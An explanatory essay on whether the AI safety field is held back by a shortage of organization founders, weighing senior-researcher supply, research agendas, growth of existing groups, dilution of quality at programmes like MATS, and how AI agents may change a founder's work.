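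A new organization's effect on the supply of senior researchers depends on how many juniors it trains to supervise others, and how quickly. Suppose a new institute takes two senior researchers from other groups and hires six juniors, and two of the juniors can supervise after three years. The field has fewer senior people available for those three years, and then the two new supervisors make up the loss. If only one junior learns to supervise, the field is still one senior researcher short. A founder's ability to train people therefore matters as much to the field's growth as the founder's own research.

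Founders are also often senior researchers, and a researcher who leaves a team to start an institute stops supervising that team. So if funders persuaded 20 more senior researchers to become founders, *F* would rise by 20 and *S* would fall by 20. In the model at the start, that would take the field from 30 organizations to 25, because each organization needs two senior researchers and only 50 would be left. A programme manager who becomes a founder raises *F* without lowering *S*, which is a good reason to look for founders outside research and pair them with a researcher.

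A lack of research agendas is harder to detect, but Kidd doesn't think it is the problem. He lists lines of research that could take in many more people, including AI control, interpretability, oversight methods that keep working as AI systems improve, and getting AI systems to cooperate. He says in *AI safety undervalues founders* that if ideas were scarce, the field should offer prizes for them and start incubators for agendas as well as organizations. Most clever people have never worked on AI safety, so reaching more of them should also bring in ideas.

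But founders do seem to cluster in the same research areas. Of the 15 technical organizations on the list that started in 2024, six work on interpretability and only one works on AI control. The founders may have good reasons for this, and the six may differ a lot from each other. The same pattern would also appear if interpretability offered new groups an established set of questions and founders lacked convincing ideas for anything else.

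The agendas Kidd lists could also be worth much less than he thinks. Habryka believes that much of the fastest-growing applied safety research has done little to make future systems safer. If he is right, the field has room for many more people but has few agendas that deserve a new institute. A founder with an original and correct view of the problem would then be worth far more than one who can hire quickly.

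### Could existing organizations grow instead?

The field can add researchers without adding organizations, but Hobbhahn thought existing groups would grow too slowly. He compared alignment to the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people, and the Apollo programme, which employed about 400,000. If alignment is about that hard, the field would have to grow roughly a thousandfold. He thought a handful of existing organizations could manage tenfold growth every four years, but that his preferred rate of tenfold every two years would probably require new ones.

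The field has grown more slowly than either. The compiler of the organization list estimated that about 400 people worked full time on AI safety in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. That is growth of roughly 40% a year, and at that rate the field would take about seven years to grow tenfold. By Hobbhahn's own reasoning, existing organizations could in principle have grown faster than the whole field did.

Habryka thinks scarce founders could still limit how many organizations the field can have. He told Kidd that someone who only wants to make the field bigger should work for Anthropic, Google DeepMind or FAR.AI, which can take in huge numbers of people. He doesn't recommend this, because he thinks the results of many such organizations growing would be quite bad. Kidd replied that a great founder would do more by starting a new research organization or training programme.

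Adding 1,100 jobs to the field would take 110 new organizations of ten people, or about 110 existing ones that each hire ten more. Both would be hard. Most of the technical organizations on the list are so small that hiring ten people would at least triple their staff, and growing that fast can go badly, as it did at Redwood. But five larger organizations (the UK AISI, Anthropic, METR, Google DeepMind and Goodfire, an interpretability company) together had about 180 technical safety staff on the list. Doubling that number would add as many jobs as 18 new organizations of ten, without needing 18 new founders.

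Existing organizations can also host new teams. Coefficient Giving accepts proposals for such teams, and Arcadia Impact's alignment team started this way. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker also suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which did research, run a fellowship. The institute had already considered a fellowship, and the advice and a grant persuaded it to start one. The fellowship didn't need a new founder, legal entity or board.

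The leader of a hosted team still needs a research agenda and has to supervise people. But the host deals with payroll, contracts and office leases, and it can step in if the team goes wrong, so there is much less need for one person to have both abilities. The main drawback is a loss of independence. A team inside an institute needs the institute's approval for what it studies, and a team inside an AI company may find it hard to publish bad news about its employer. Habryka thinks working at the leading companies has pressured many safety researchers to understate how dangerous AI is.

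New organizations also let the field try more approaches. If ten groups' agendas each have an independent 10% chance of turning out to be important, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. An institute with 100 staff can also run ten agendas, but one leader chooses them all, so they are more likely to be wrong for the same reason. Ten separate groups lose this advantage if their founders all choose interpretability.

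### Does faster growth lower quality?

Kidd's main argument for founders is that they multiply other people's work. Mentor applications at MATS grow by a factor of 1.5 a year, according to the lower of the figures in the two versions of his essay. If jobs grew that fast, the field would grow about 26-fold in eight years, compared with sixfold at its present rate of 1.25 a year. He therefore wants founders who build places for people to train and work.

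One reader replied that multiplier effects are hard to get and easy to overestimate, because people drift away from the right problem towards easier ones. Suppose a founder's programme helps 20 people a year into the field, and half of them would have entered it anyway. If 30% of the other ten work on something important, the founder has added three useful researchers a year, but if only 10% do, the founder has added one and could have done nearly as well by staying in research.

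The wider worry is that growth dilutes the field, and an influential 2022 memo argued against trying to build a mass movement for this reason. Kidd notes that the AI companies have since grown two- or threefold each year without worrying much about it. He says funders and selective programmes can keep their standards high however many people apply, forums can moderate harder, and funders can slow the field down again as a last resort. He would expect the field to achieve more in total even if the average researcher got worse.

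Habryka objected that some of the people who fail to get in would think they deserved the field's money and jobs, and would learn to look like good candidates or would push for lower standards. All the signals that funders rely on would then become less useful. He compared this to pressure on elite universities to lower their admission standards. Kidd answered that the bar at MATS had risen with every programme for four years and that rejected applicants hadn't put much pressure on him to lower it, though he acknowledged that the pressure might come later.

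Kidd and Habryka also interpret MATS's acceptance rates differently. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in the summer of 2022 but 27% of those who applied for the winter of 2026, and its acceptance rate for fellows also fell steeply. Kidd cited these figures to give a fuller picture, and Habryka replied that his theory predicts a falling acceptance rate.

An invented example shows how both could be right. A programme has 1,000 applicants, 100 of them suitable. It admits 80% of the suitable people and 5% of the rest, so 80 of the 125 people admitted (64%) are suitable. The field then becomes fashionable, and the programme gets 4,000 applicants, 200 of them suitable. It makes its test harder and admits 60% of the suitable people and 4% of the rest, so 120 of the 272 people admitted (44%) are suitable.

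The acceptance rate has fallen from 12.5% to 6.8%, and the programme produces 40 more suitable people, which is Kidd's point. But most participants are now unsuitable, which is what Habryka thinks he has seen at MATS. Whether growth was worthwhile depends on what the 152 unsuitable people do. They do little harm if they leave for ordinary jobs, but the test will get worse if they become mentors and judge the next round of applicants.

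Kidd's better evidence is that mentors rate participants more highly than they used to. Habryka suspected that ratings rose because more of the mentors now want only machine learning skill. MATS could check this by comparing the ratings the same mentors gave in different years.

If funders make founding well paid and prestigious, as Kidd would like, they will attract more people who mainly want the pay and prestige. This may be a bigger problem with founders than with researchers, because funders have much weaker ways of testing founders. The former Coefficient Giving grantmaker met people who were trying to fool funders, but far fewer than expected. That was before Project Tailwind offered seed grants of up to $20 million to strangers, which may attract more of them.

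### Do AI agents change the founder's job?

AI agents that run experiments might let a founder manage fewer people. Suppose a supervisor spends a quarter of a day each week on each researcher's personal and practical problems and another quarter checking that researcher's results. An institute with 15 researchers then needs 7.5 days of supervision a week, so the founder has to hire or train other managers. If agents let 5 researchers produce as much as 15 did, the time spent on personal and practical problems falls from 3.75 days to 1.25, but checking still takes 3.75 days because there are just as many results. The total is 5 days, which one person could just about do.

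In this example the founder needs less management ability but spends three-quarters of the week on research judgement instead of half. If agents' mistakes are also harder to spot, checking will take longer and could use up the time saved. Researchers with good judgement but little talent for managing would gain the most, and good managers who can't judge research would have less to offer.

The spring 2026 review concluded that recent AI progress is already shifting demand towards senior people and will probably make juniors less useful, which fits Epoch AI's forecast about pay. If agents raise what AI companies will pay for people with good research judgement, some potential founders will become harder to recruit just as founding gets easier.

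Agents may also help safety research less than they help other research. *AI #194* (thezvi, November 2026) reports a finding that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, underperforms on safety research tasks. If that is true of other models, alignment founders will need human staff for longer than founders of ordinary software companies. A founder who builds tools around agents, as Coordinal's did, also has to keep guessing what the next models will do.

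AI agents that write well also create work for grantmakers. A plausible proposal now takes very little effort to produce, but grantmakers still have to find out whether a capable person is behind it. Coefficient Giving's automatic filter for AI-written submissions saves some of that work, though it will presumably reject a few good founders who used AI to help write their proposals.

Forecasts of AI progress also affect whether new organizations are worth starting. According to thezvi, many people moved their forecasts sharply forward in November, after METR reported on how much AI is speeding up AI research. He thinks some overreacted, and he advises preparing both for upheaval in 2027 and for a 2029 that looks mostly normal.

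If upheaval comes in 2027, an institute that starts now will barely have hired its first team, and the field would do better to fund organizations that already work. If the world still looks mostly normal in 2029, the same institute will have had time to train its own senior researchers. Funders can't know which will happen, so they have a reason to fund both new and existing organizations, but the sooner they expect upheaval, the less a shortage of new founders should worry them.
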